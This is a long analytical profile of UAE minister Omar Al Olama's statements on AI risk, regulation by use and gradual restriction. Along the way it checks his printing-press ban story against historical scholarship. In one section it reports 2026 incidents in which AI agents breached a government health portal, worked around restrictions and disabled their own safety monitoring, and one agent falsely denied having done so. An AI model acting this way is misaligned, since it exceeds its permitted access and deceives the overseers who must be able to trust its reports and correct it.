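# Omar Sultan Al Olama on AI Risk, Regulation and Global Governance

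## Who is Omar Al Olama, and what did he say about AI before ChatGPT?

Omar Sultan Al Olama, born in Dubai in 1990, is the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence. The UAE, a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, created the post in October 2017, the first of its kind in any country. He has held it since, and has spoken often about what AI could do for a small, rich state, which of its dangers deserve worry, how governments should write rules for it and how far they need to agree with one another. He had been minister for five years when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Its success drew public attention to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

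### Promoter and regulator

Al Olama was 27 when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, made him minister for artificial intelligence in a cabinet reshuffle. The sheikh wanted the UAE to be the "world's most prepared country" for AI, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Al Olama had been deputy director of future development in the prime minister's office. He was also managing director of the World Governments Summit (then the World Government Summit), a yearly meeting of officials and executives in Dubai, which gave him an international audience from the start.

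According to his official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, his portfolio expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, and in 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office. The Milken Institute's *Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* also lists him as director general of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. He is now vice chair of the summit and chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. According to the official biography, he aims to double the digital economy's contribution to the country's non-oil output within a decade.

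The largest change came on 14 June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed approved a single national body for data, AI and digital government. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* names Al Olama as its chairman. *UAE creates Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Ata, 2026) uses the body's longer name, as do other reports. The authority answers directly to the cabinet and merges three bodies: Al Olama's own AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator and the UAE Data Office. It proposes laws, sets standards for data and AI, and checks that federal bodies comply. It also leads the national AI strategy, works to raise the digital economy's share of national output, and builds government services on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

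Al Olama both promotes AI and helps to govern it. These duties can conflict, since an official responsible for growth has a reason to see a danger as distant or a rule as premature. His judgments may still be right, but the possible conflict is a reason to examine the arguments behind them. Both roles appear in an interview with the technology site Verdict, which Retail Banker International carried after the 2020 reshuffle. Al Olama courted foreign start-ups, telling them that in the UAE they could get "face time" with senior officials and ask for changes to regulations that stood in their way. In his next answer, he explained why people need not fear intelligent computers.

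It is unclear how much the new authority will regulate. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the country's 2021 personal data protection law still lacks the detailed regulations needed to make it workable, and that no regulator has a clear mandate to enforce it against private companies. The Data Office, which the authority absorbed, never became fully operational. The firm expects the authority to issue the regulations and enforce the law against private companies, but does not know how soon. The official announcement gives the authority compliance powers over federal entities and does not mention private companies.

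### First statements, 2017 and early 2018

Al Olama gave his first public remarks as minister at an energy prize event in Abu Dhabi, hours after taking the oath. He said existing AI was "very narrow", according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces or steering a car. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might threaten mankind. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Al Olama answered that such issues "are still a long time away" and that he did not expect the world to "see the negative any time soon". He preferred to talk about climate change, where he thought AI could offer a "quick win" by helping to distribute, use and store energy more efficiently.

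"Very narrow" was a fair description of AI in 2017. The forecast is harder to judge because "any time soon" isn't a specific date.

He went a little further that December at the Dubai Press Club, in remarks summarised in GESS Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Minister discusses AI and related misconception at DPC panel discussion*. Discussing the warnings of Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, he said that AI could destroy humanity, though perhaps only in the far future, and that nobody should neglect the risks of developing it so quickly. He sorted AI into systems that analyse, systems that produce information, and systems that teach themselves and run everything on their own. He called the last kind the most dangerous, but said it was still in its infancy. He played down a video of a drone used for crime, saying that techniques existed to limit AI and that the right laws could avert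 its side effects. He said that drafting such laws was his ministry's main purpose.

In February 2018 Al Olama described his duties to the American magazine Entrepreneur. *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech* (Johnson, 2018) lists among them growing local talent, bringing AI into government and encouraging a global discussion of the warning signs that governments should watch to avert "potentially catastrophic outcomes". He said more about what AI could do for a small country. He reasoned that a nation of 1.4 billion people can find 30 million talented ones and a nation of 40 million cannot, but that population would matter less to a state that owned "one system that can outsmart a thousand Nobel laureates". This does not contradict his remark about narrow AI four months earlier, because he was imagining a future machine. Still, such a system is close to what Hawking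 and Musk feared. Al Olama presented it as a national asset, and in the published interview he did not discuss how to keep control of it.

### The Dubai roundtables

The global discussion began that same month, when Al Olama hosted the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable on 10 February 2018, the day before the summit opened. The Future Society, a think tank then based at Harvard's Kennedy School, co-organised the event and later said that the minister had commissioned it. Al Olama was convening foreign experts less than four months into the job, though he has since said that he once thought the UAE could act alone on AI.

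The organisers' press release, The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), reports almost 100 participants from more than 20 countries, including scientists, regulators, investors and international organisations. Their task was to draft policy recommendations and a roadmap that countries worldwide might adopt. Futurism, a technology news site whose reporter attended, called the meeting "secretive" and reported more than 50 leading experts, including people from IBM, Facebook, Amazon and the United Nations.

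According to Futurism, the participants agreed that governments were too slow, but on little else. One recommended that every country appoint an AI minister. Others asked why a government shouldn't then have a minister of DNA too, and wanted more granular solutions. Some proposed paying companies to innovate, which drew the objection that governments would lose oversight where they needed more of it. Someone suggested opening the technology to everyone to put them on an equal footing, but this raised the fear that people would deliberately use AI to cause harm. The group gradually came to favour funding only specific tasks and opening only specific things, but didn't settle who would choose them.

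At the summit itself, Al Olama moderated a session titled "Can We Govern AI". His guest, the self-driving car pioneer Sebastian Thrun, thought education was the best way for governments to deal with AI, according to the press release *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (Zawya, 2018).

The roundtable produced a summary report. It also produced an action plan for the minister, The Future Society told the Internet Governance Forum in *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018). The report's main findings survive in the following year's programme, which Juárez Mojica (2019), a Mexican telecoms commissioner, attached to an account of his trip. According to the report, some human agency is essential, though the right degree of intervention varies with the system and over time. The report supported government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems and regulatory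 sandboxes, which let companies try out new technology under a regulator's supervision. It also supported measuring AI's impact on citizens' well-being, not only on economic output.

The second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, was much bigger, with 250 participants according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*. Fourteen expert groups, which had prepared through background papers and calls, discussed subjects from geopolitics and the courts to AI in developing countries. One group covered the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, chaired that session. Daniel Faggella of the research firm Emerj (2019), who sat in on it, noticed people from OpenAI at the event and judged that AGI was not yet the main concern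 of policy experts but was coming to their attention. Marek Havrda of the AI company GoodAI, another participant, concluded in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (2019) that experts understood the immediate and existential risks fairly well but had neglected those in between. He supported a joint international project to build AGI, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, and agreements on how to share the benefits.

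The organisers had wanted to create the world's authoritative forum on AI policy and a governance framework that other states could use, but the documented results are limited to reports, proposals and a network of people. A neighbouring meeting had a clearer outcome, to which the UAE made a useful but limited contribution. On 8 and 9 February 2019 an expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, met in Dubai and, according to Juárez Mojica, approved a draft set of AI principles in general terms. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted the finished version in May, making it the first set of intergovernmental guidelines on AI. The UAE was not one of the 42. In its list of the group's members, the OECD thanks Al Olama's ministry and the Massachusetts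 Institute of Technology for each hosting a meeting, and includes his adviser Cyrus Hodes among more than fifty experts.

### Which fears he took seriously, 2019 to 2022

Al Olama gave his fullest early statement on AI's dangers in a 2019 interview at a Dubai technology summit, published by Gulf News as *AI is not the answer to everything, says AI minister*. He said Musk's warnings concerned AGI, which he described as a technology that humans cannot contain or control. He agreed that people should fear it but thought it was far off: "It might happen in 50 years, it might happen in 1,000 years." Giving such a wide range comes close to admitting that he did not know. He had little basis for ruling out twenty years, and he gave no argument for the lower figure of fifty. His roundtable had set up a group on governing AGI earlier that year, so he evidently thought the subject worth some experts'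 time.

Autonomous weapons worried him more, even though narrow AI is enough to build them. He called them "scary" and said that governments had a responsibility to agree on an international treaty. He was less alarmed about surveillance. He thought the public might accept a small loss of privacy in return for much more safety, but would object if it got no safety in return. He said his ministry had "no ambitions" to use AI for surveillance for its own sake, though it would explore the idea if it could make people safer.

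He was just as keen for the UAE to win the AI race. In September 2019 he told Al-Monitor, a news site on the Middle East, that the country should lead the AI revolution and not wait to follow. That November he told a business school audience that whoever led the AI race would lead the future, and recalled, as he often did, the Middle East's rejection of the printing press. IMD's *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future, UAE minister says* (2019) also reports his warning in the same speech that hundreds of thousands of people would lose their jobs if governments deployed AI only for economic gain. He added that policymakers had to understand the technology before they wrote rules for it, and that the UAE was training 100 officials.

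Some of his claims from these years were salesmanship. In Oxford Business Group's *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for a 2020 business guide to Abu Dhabi, he said that the UAE's data "is not biased" because its economy and society are so international. A mixed population may widen the range of people in a dataset, but it doesn't ensure that everyone is recorded, or recorded fairly. The 2018 roundtable had already listed algorithmic bias as a problem for further study.

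In the Verdict interview, he listed frightening prospects such as engineered viruses and quantum computers that break into every machine on the planet. He said there were "many roadblocks" on the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but didn't name any. He wanted attention on present harms, including pollution from data centres and the shortage of women and people of colour in technology. He admitted that the UAE might not have all the answers, and for that reason argued for what he and others call agile regulation, in which governments introduce rules early, keep them light and revise them quickly as their effects become visible.

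In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Al Olama described a harm that AI was already doing. He told Deseret News (2022), an American newspaper, that algorithms can trap people in an echo chamber where they see only views they like, and that the results "can take generations to reverse". He saw it as his job to work with companies and other governments to counter this. He attributed fears of a "Terminator" scenario to ignorance, saying that people who hear only that a government will deploy AI fall back on science fiction. A month later, the Taipei Times (2022) quoted him saying that every country, including the UAE, wants economic gain, but that the UAE also wanted AI to be developed and used responsibly.

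### A note on the sources

Many reports of Al Olama's views come from UAE state or state-linked media, which summarise him favourably. The account of his Press Club appearance quotes the club's acting director but not Al Olama, so his exact words on the destruction of humanity are lost. Transcripts and full interviews, such as those from Deseret News, Oxford Business Group and Verdict, are better evidence of his views because they preserve his wording and the questions he was answering. They are weaker evidence for his claims about the UAE's record, which need support from other sources.

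## How dangerous does he think AI is?

Since ChatGPT appeared, Al Olama has spoken more urgently about AI's dangers, while telling people not to be afraid. He worries about people deliberately using AI for bad ends (misuse), about AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them (loss of control), and about existential risk, which could come from either. He also worries that ignorant officials might mishandle all of these dangers. He has said a good deal about misuse and officials' ignorance, but very little about extinction.

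### Misinformation, drones and delay

In 2023 he put misinformation near the top of his list of concerns. He said in a TIME interview, *Omar Al Olama*, that countries with upcoming elections had to tackle language models that could spread it. His example was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly affected the American stock market before people realized it was false. He asked what would happen if someone coordinated such an effort and most people believed it. He also said bad actors are "always a lot more agile" than governments.

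The Pentagon image is a fair but modest example. A single fake did some damage, and the correction came quickly. Al Olama was guessing, reasonably, that a coordinated campaign would do much worse. His claim that bad actors are always closer to the cutting edge than "the good players" is too sweeping. Swindlers and propagandists may pick up a new tool faster than a ministry does, but in 2023 a handful of companies built the most capable models.

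He sounded more alarmed on 11 October 2023, at a meeting on generative AI in Dubai. Cabral's *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* reports his view that governments had to deal with the risks now to prevent a "big catastrophe". He thought waiting 20 years would be too late, and his "biggest fear" was that governments would take too long. He gave military drones as an example, which he thought could work well for armies, "but then if this goes wrong, it's a big issue". He didn't say whether he meant a malfunction or an enemy with its own drones.

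Four years earlier, he had said AGI was between 50 and 1,000 years away. His 2023 warning is consistent with that forecast, because a catastrophe involving drones or disinformation doesn't require AGI. But his view of how long governments could wait had changed. Cabral also mentions, as background, the May 2023 statement in which scientists and executives warned of human extinction, but Al Olama does not endorse it in the quoted remarks.

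Another newspaper covered the same speech under nearly the opposite headline. Arab News' *Generative AI should not be feared despite risks* (2023) reports that he acknowledged the concerns but saw no reason to be scared, and urged people to turn their anxiety about jobs into action. Both accounts are accurate. He usually gives a warning and a reassurance together, so a single headline is a poor guide to what he thinks.

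### Five out of ten

The following month he worried that fear played too large a part in the public debate. He told Al-Monitor that governments should not retreat into "a cocoon" or be "blinded by the optimism". At a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi, someone on a panel asked him to place himself on a scale from one, the most pessimistic, to ten, the most optimistic, and he chose five.

He gave his reason the next day, in a podcast interview published as Fortune's *Insight from the UAE’s minister for A.I* (2023). He said people should be concerned about any government official who answers six or above, or four or below, because officials have to be "dead center". In his view, officials who are too impressed by AI's promises will overlook its problems, while those who are too pessimistic will over-regulate and keep a useful technology from the public.

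This is a rule for how officials should behave more than an assessment of the evidence. If five were his estimate of the situation, he would have to accept that a well-informed minister elsewhere might choose four or seven, and that he might too after another year of progress. He didn't allow for either possibility. Yet moments later he said that the risks differ from country to country, depending on the job market and on whether a country develops AI or only receives it. In the TIME interview he had contrasted the UAE, with its new roads, with countries that have more than a million truck drivers and infrastructure unready for self-driving vehicles. A minister in one of those countries could reasonably choose four.

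The rule still has some merit. Ministers constantly hear from companies with products to sell and campaigners with a cause, and reserve protects them from both. But if an official would answer "five" whatever the facts were, the public learns nothing about the facts from that answer. The scale also measures hope against fear, so someone who expects enormous benefits and thinks a catastrophe quite likely might choose five, as might someone who expects little of either.

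He again linked his attitude to his office at a Dubai event in April 2025, where he called himself pro-regulation "by virtue of my post" (Abbas 2025, Khaleej Times). In the same speech he warned against over-regulating. His public statements are therefore better evidence of what he thinks a minister should say than of how likely he privately thinks a disaster is.

### Davos, and the comparison with social media

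At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Al Olama named AI, climate change and pandemics as the three big challenges facing the human race, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. This is the closest he has come since ChatGPT's release to describing AI as a threat to humanity as a whole. But each of the three could do immense damage without ending the species. When he compared AI with climate change in the Fortune interview, he gave practical reasons: no country can deal with either alone, delay makes both harder to solve, and there are too few experts. The Davos list therefore shows how large he thinks the problem is, but not that he thinks AI might kill everyone.

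He also complained at Davos that certain players were approaching AI "with ignorance". In the Fortune interview, he had also called ignorance a big issue for governments and described the UAE's remedy, an eight-month course with the University of Oxford that more than 400 officials of director rank or higher had completed. By September 2026, the UAE said it had trained 80,000 government employees as part of its work on agentic AI, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تشارك تجربتها في تطوير الجيل الجديد من العمل الحكومي* (2026). These numbers are large for a small country, but they don't show how much of the training dealt with safety, and a civil servant can learn to use an AI agent well without learning how to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

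In October 2024, at another World Economic Forum meeting, in Dubai, he again warned against delay. He said governments could not afford to wait for AI "to get out of hand", as quoted by Alomar in *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*. Social media was already a problem in 2007 and 2008, he said, but governments were only now discussing solutions, after it had affected politics and mental health. The comparison suggests he meant that regulators could lose control of AI's effects on society, rather than that machines could escape human control. He added that the use of technology for harm as well as good was nothing new.

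The comparison with social media is a decent argument for early rules, but it is less helpful on loss of control in the narrower sense. The harms of social media built up over years, in public view, and governments could still act late, though the delay did harm. An AI agent that gets around its restrictions can do damage within hours, perhaps before anyone notices.

### The CNBC interview

By 2025 Al Olama was emphasizing speed more. Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* reports that he described the UAE as focused on accelerating AI over the next decade and unwilling to get caught up in a debate about regulation versus innovation. He also sees danger in moving slowly. He said in an interview for Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* (2026) that the next 50 years would determine whether the UAE used AI to strengthen its position in the world or became one of many countries competing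 for a smaller share of the market.

In July 2026, at the United Nations' AI dialogue in Geneva, he asked delegates to be cautiously optimistic but warned that AI could become "tyrannical" if only a few people had access to it, according to The National (2026). Three months later, he also described the UAE's position as cautiously optimistic in an interview with the American business broadcaster CNBC. *عمر العلماء* (2026), published in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan on 8 October, paraphrases the interview in Arabic, so it is a guide to his arguments but not his exact words.

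Al Bayan reported that he thought the global debate had taken a dangerous turn towards extreme pessimism. The UAE recognised that there were risks, but it would not slow AI development or ask companies to halt progress, and he considered it quite wrong to obstruct innovation. Asked about recent leaks and breaches, he replied that people greatly exaggerated both the capabilities of AI systems and their actual effects. He accepted that some risk existed but dismissed scenarios of bleak destruction. He thought the proper question was how to hold AI companies accountable, not whether the technology was dangerous.

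The strength of his claims depends on two ambiguities in the Arabic. Al Bayan reports his view of destruction with a verb that can mean either that he ruled it out or that he thought it unlikely. If he only thought it unlikely, he would still have a reason to prepare for it. The phrase about breaches could refer to intruders breaking into AI companies or to the companies' own systems breaking into others. His point about exaggerated capabilities would be much bolder if he meant break-ins by the AI systems.

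"Cautious optimism" is also a little inconsistent with his 2023 advice to be concerned about officials at six or above, since in ordinary English a cautious optimist is around six. He may simply mean five. But in 2023 he warned equally against optimism and pessimism, whereas in October 2026 he mainly targeted the pessimists.

### The calls for a slowdown

The pessimists by then included people who build the technology. *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist thought AI development needed to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had also called for slower development, with backing from Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026). *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) said company heads wanted international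 cooperation to slow development, set safety standards and manage risks. They spoke after a series of hacking incidents involving AI and a public warning from an employee resigning from Anthropic.

In mid-September, Al Olama was in San Francisco for Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's yearly conference, where Amodei called for greater transparency and stronger safety practices, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). Members of the UAE delegation attended a session with Amodei. On stage, Al Olama talked about a danger to computer systems. He said data centres had become targets and were now "more important than bridges" because people's whole lives depended on them. *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told him the company had lost both its UAE data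 centres on the first day of the war in the region.

As Al Bayan reports it, Al Olama's reply to the calls for a slowdown partly addresses a proposal the company heads had not made. They had asked for a slower pace under common standards, not a halt to progress. Governments would not have been forcing the idea on an unwilling industry either, since its best-known leaders were asking for it. Al Olama also rejected slowing down, but Al Bayan records little argument against it beyond his general claim that obstructing innovation is a mistake.

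Al Olama could have made better arguments against a slowdown. One expert thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that critics doubted the industry would follow through. Both are reasons to expect a slowdown to fail, but neither shows that AI is safe. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, favoured pacing development until AI companies had confidence in their products but saw no need for new regulations, according to Times of Oman's *Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei bat for AI safety and transparency* (2026). Al Olama is less willing than Huang to slow down and more willing to put legal responsibility on companies.

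### What the misbehaving agents showed

The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 are a harder test of his view that people exaggerate what AI can do. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

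Some of the evidence came too late for Al Olama to consider. The day after Al Bayan's article, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, including one in which an agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

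His claim about effects is still reasonably well supported, since Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal and nothing in these cases comes near mass destruction. But his claim about capabilities no longer holds. AI that can get into a government portal or interfere with its own monitoring is not the "very narrow" technology he described in a 2017 panel discussion reported by The National, and people who fear loss of control had predicted this kind of failure. The small consequences are also weak evidence of safety, because agents have so far had limited access to important systems. That access is growing, in the UAE as much as anywhere. The government plans to move half of its services, sectors and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to Al Bayan.

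Anthropic's response also weakens his case against putting the brakes on AI. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which slowed one risky activity without affecting the rest of its work. Al Olama could support similar measures without asking any company to stop its work.

According to Al Bayan, he told CNBC that the UAE's own rules ensure that AI does not get out of control or spread misinformation. This is hard to believe because an American company's agent entered Australia's portal. He had made the same point to Fortune, saying that the harm from a failure in one country would spread to others.

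He cannot attribute all the alarm to company hype either. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no product to sell, warned in 2026 of catastrophic harm. Al-Ittihad's *خبراء يدعون إلى "إجراءات فورية" لمنع خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that on 13 October more than 200 AI and cybersecurity researchers called for immediate action to prevent more incidents of models getting out of control, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. These warnings do not prove that a catastrophe is likely, but they do mean that he needs to explain why the experts are wrong, and Al Bayan's account contains no such explanation.

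### Extinction and probabilities

Al Olama has discussed whether AI could destroy humanity at least twice, and both accounts paraphrase him. At the Dubai Press Club in 2017, he said it was possible, though perhaps only in the far future. In the CNBC interview, he either dismissed the idea or thought it unlikely, depending on the translation. If the stronger translation is right, his confidence that AI will not destroy humanity has grown over nine years in which AI has become far more capable, and he hasn't said what persuaded him.

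He has not given a probability in any of these statements. His five out of ten describes his mood and does not mean a 50% chance of anything. Some people in the field do give figures. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. Such figures are personal guesses, but unlike a phrase such as "cautious optimism", they let others see how far apart two people's views are.

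He may also be drawing the line between misuse and extinction too sharply. Four days after Al Bayan's article, Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) covered research that treats deliberate misuse as one way humanity might end. Misuse is the danger Al Olama has taken most seriously all along. He was soon warning about catastrophes again, this time from autonomous weapons, as Christou's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026) reported on 14 October. On 26 October he predicted disruption to both the public and private sectors, according to Abigael's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026).

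## How does he think AI should be regulated?

Al Olama wants rules for AI that come early and stay light. He has made the case piece by piece, in speeches and interviews between 2019 and 2026. In order, his argument runs like this:

1. A society that overregulates a new technology can fall behind for centuries, as the Middle East did with the printing press.
2. AI is many technologies, so governments should write separate rules for each use of it (regulation by use).
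3. Officials have to understand a technology before they can write good rules for it.
4. A government should allow a new tool, watch its effects and tighten the rules step by step if harm appears (gradual restriction), while talking to the companies that make it.

The printing press carries much of the weight. Without it, he has little to show that strict early rules do lasting damage.

### The printing press

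He told the story of the printing press ban most fully at Fortune's conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In the recording that Fortune published, he says that technology put the Middle East far ahead of the rest of the world between 813 and 1550. He says the region then banned the printing press, for 189 years by his count, because three groups took their fears to the sultan. Calligraphers expected to lose their jobs and asked for protection. Religious scholars warned that people would print fake versions of the Quran and corrupt society. The sultan's top advisers admitted that they didn't know what the machine would do, and proposed to ban it, watch what happened elsewhere and then reconsider. Al Olama likened these fears to present worries about AI: lost jobs, misinformation and fear of the unknown.

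He doesn't conclude that governments should ignore such fears. Hetzner (2023), in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, reports that he proposes "three Rs" for workers. People whose jobs are disrupted learn a different job (reskill), people who keep theirs get the means to do more with AI (retool), and those too old to retrain can stop working early (retire).

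The details change between tellings. IMD reported that in 2019 he mentioned only the fear of fake religious texts and dated the mistake to 1455. In his interview with Oxford Business Group, the ban covered the Arab world and lasted 200 years. In Hetzner's account, the ban came in 1515, under the Ottoman sultan Selim I. But Selim didn't conquer Syria and Egypt until 1516 and 1517, so a 1515 order wouldn't have reached most Arabs. The figure of 189 years doesn't fit either date if the ban ended in 1727, when the first Muslim-run press in Istanbul got its permit.

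### Did the ban happen?

The Ottoman ban on printing probably did not happen in the form Al Olama describes. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story that two sultans outlawed printing to a rumour in early modern Europe. Ottomans adopted it in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. The sources available to scholars "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing", she wrote, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz at Harvard, attributes the claim in *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* to the French writer André Thevet, who made it in 1584 without evidence. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the alleged bans of 1485 and 1515 unfounded, and adds that traders brought books in Arabic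 type from Europe to sell in the empire from very early on.

Other communities in the empire were already printing. According to Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, published a code of Jewish law in Istanbul in December 1493 with Sultan Bayezid II's approval. The city's Jewish presses went on to produce about 800 works in Hebrew characters. Armenian printers followed in 1567 and Greek ones in 1627. Fear of the unknown is a poor explanation for two centuries of delay, because the sultans' advisers had a working example in their own capital.

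Historians still disagree about how free Muslims were to print. Titleman writes that in the 1490s the authorities allowed only non-Muslims to use the press, which would have barred most of the population. He also lists explanations that don't require a ban: fine manuscripts had prestige, cheap ones could compete with printed books on price, and Arabic type was hard to cast and set. Ibrahim Müteferrika, who ran the press permitted in 1727, produced 17 books before it closed in 1742, while Jonah Ashkenazi, a Jewish printer in Istanbul, published 125. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the 19th century, so a ban can't explain why it stayed rare for so long after the sultan had approved it.

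The evidence for the three fears is uneven. Titleman mentions a mock funeral that scribes later staged for their pens and inkwells, so some of them felt threatened. But Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, found calligraphers and religious scholars designing type, editing texts and running the business at the state press. Her evidence comes from after 1727, so it doesn't show what calligraphers wanted in 1515. The fear of false texts has better support. The religious ruling that permitted Müteferrika's press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Quran, and it appointed three scholars to check the rest for mistakes.

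### What is left of the argument

Muslims in the Ottoman Empire adopted printing very late, and the delay harmed them. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* argues that the slow spread of presses was a key reason why Ottoman rule held back education and skills in the long run, though it treats the press as necessary but not sufficient. Al Olama can therefore still say that adopting an important technology late is harmful, but he can't safely say that a ban caused the delay.

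If the obstacles were weak demand and awkward type, the policy lesson is to teach people to use a new tool and help a market grow, which the UAE is doing with AI. The story would then be little help in deciding how strict AI rules should be.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012) argue in *The political economy of mass printing* that Ottoman rulers did hold printing back through strict regulation, because the press would have weakened the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy. This is closer to Al Olama's account, but he does not list this motive. It suggests asking whether any given AI rule protects the public or the government, which is an awkward question in the UAE, where there is little press freedom.

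The 1727 terms for Müteferrika's press also show a risk in regulating by use, as Al Olama recommends. The Ottoman authorities took a similar approach, allowing the press for some purposes, forbidding it for others and appointing checkers. Their ban on his printing religious books, long the most popular kind, shows that a rule can be narrow on paper and still remove most of the market.

And even a well-documented ban would be a single case. Asbestos and leaded petrol spread with few restrictions, and governments regretted it.

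### Rules for uses, not for AI

In October 2023, Al Olama told a Dubai audience, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible." Cabral reports that he said anyone who thought otherwise was out of their mind. He explained that AI is not one tool and a self-driving car needs very different governance from a large language model or a computer vision system.

In the same speech, he also warned of a "big catastrophe" if governments took too long. He objected to a single set of rules for everything, which left room for governments to act soon on particular uses. For example, a transport regulator can set safety standards for driverless cars now, without waiting for anyone to define AI. In Geneva in 2026, he similarly called on countries to govern AI's effects.

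The UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI*, a white paper on a World Governments Summit round table with a foreword by Al Olama, adds a technical reason for regulating how AI is used. Delegates wanted AI predictions to be explainable, but found that the explanation was nearly always that the model had learned from a particular dataset. They concluded that laws about use are more workable than laws about what goes into a system. Most of the listed delegates came from the private sector, including Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. Rules on use tend to suit companies that build models, because more of the duty falls on the bank or hospital that deploys them. The delegates may still have been right, though the paper acknowledges that new designs could strengthen the case for legislation.

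Regulation by use works best when a system has one job. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and operate a computer, so its dangers aren't confined to one sector. Rules for AI in healthcare would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agent from getting into Australia's Medicare portal, because nobody had deployed it as a healthcare product. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by setting stricter rules for riskier uses and also imposing duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Al Olama has shown that one general law isn't enough, but his reasoning doesn't rule out general rules like these duties.

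### ChatGPT in Italy and the UAE

Al Olama gave his clearest example of gradual restriction in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026). He said that soon after ChatGPT came out, a European country he declined to name announced a ban. That same month, he said, the UAE cabinet embraced language models and set out to get as many people as possible to use them, because it judged that they would do more good than harm. If problems followed, the UAE would choose "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100".

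The country was Italy, whose data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The authority objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on such data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form Europeans could use to object to the use of their data.

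Al Olama is right that Italy moved fast, but "ban" is a misleading word for a temporary order that lasted about a month. Italy's privacy regulator issued the order under existing law and lifted it once the company had made changes. Al Olama gave no date or title for the cabinet's announcement, so the claim that it came in the same month as Italy's order rests on his word.

The UAE did not necessarily choose badly, since its residents kept a useful tool that Italians lost for a few weeks. But Italy got concessions that benefited people well beyond its borders. It then relaxed its restrictions, so a regulator that starts strict can also adjust gradually.

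### Can a small state push back?

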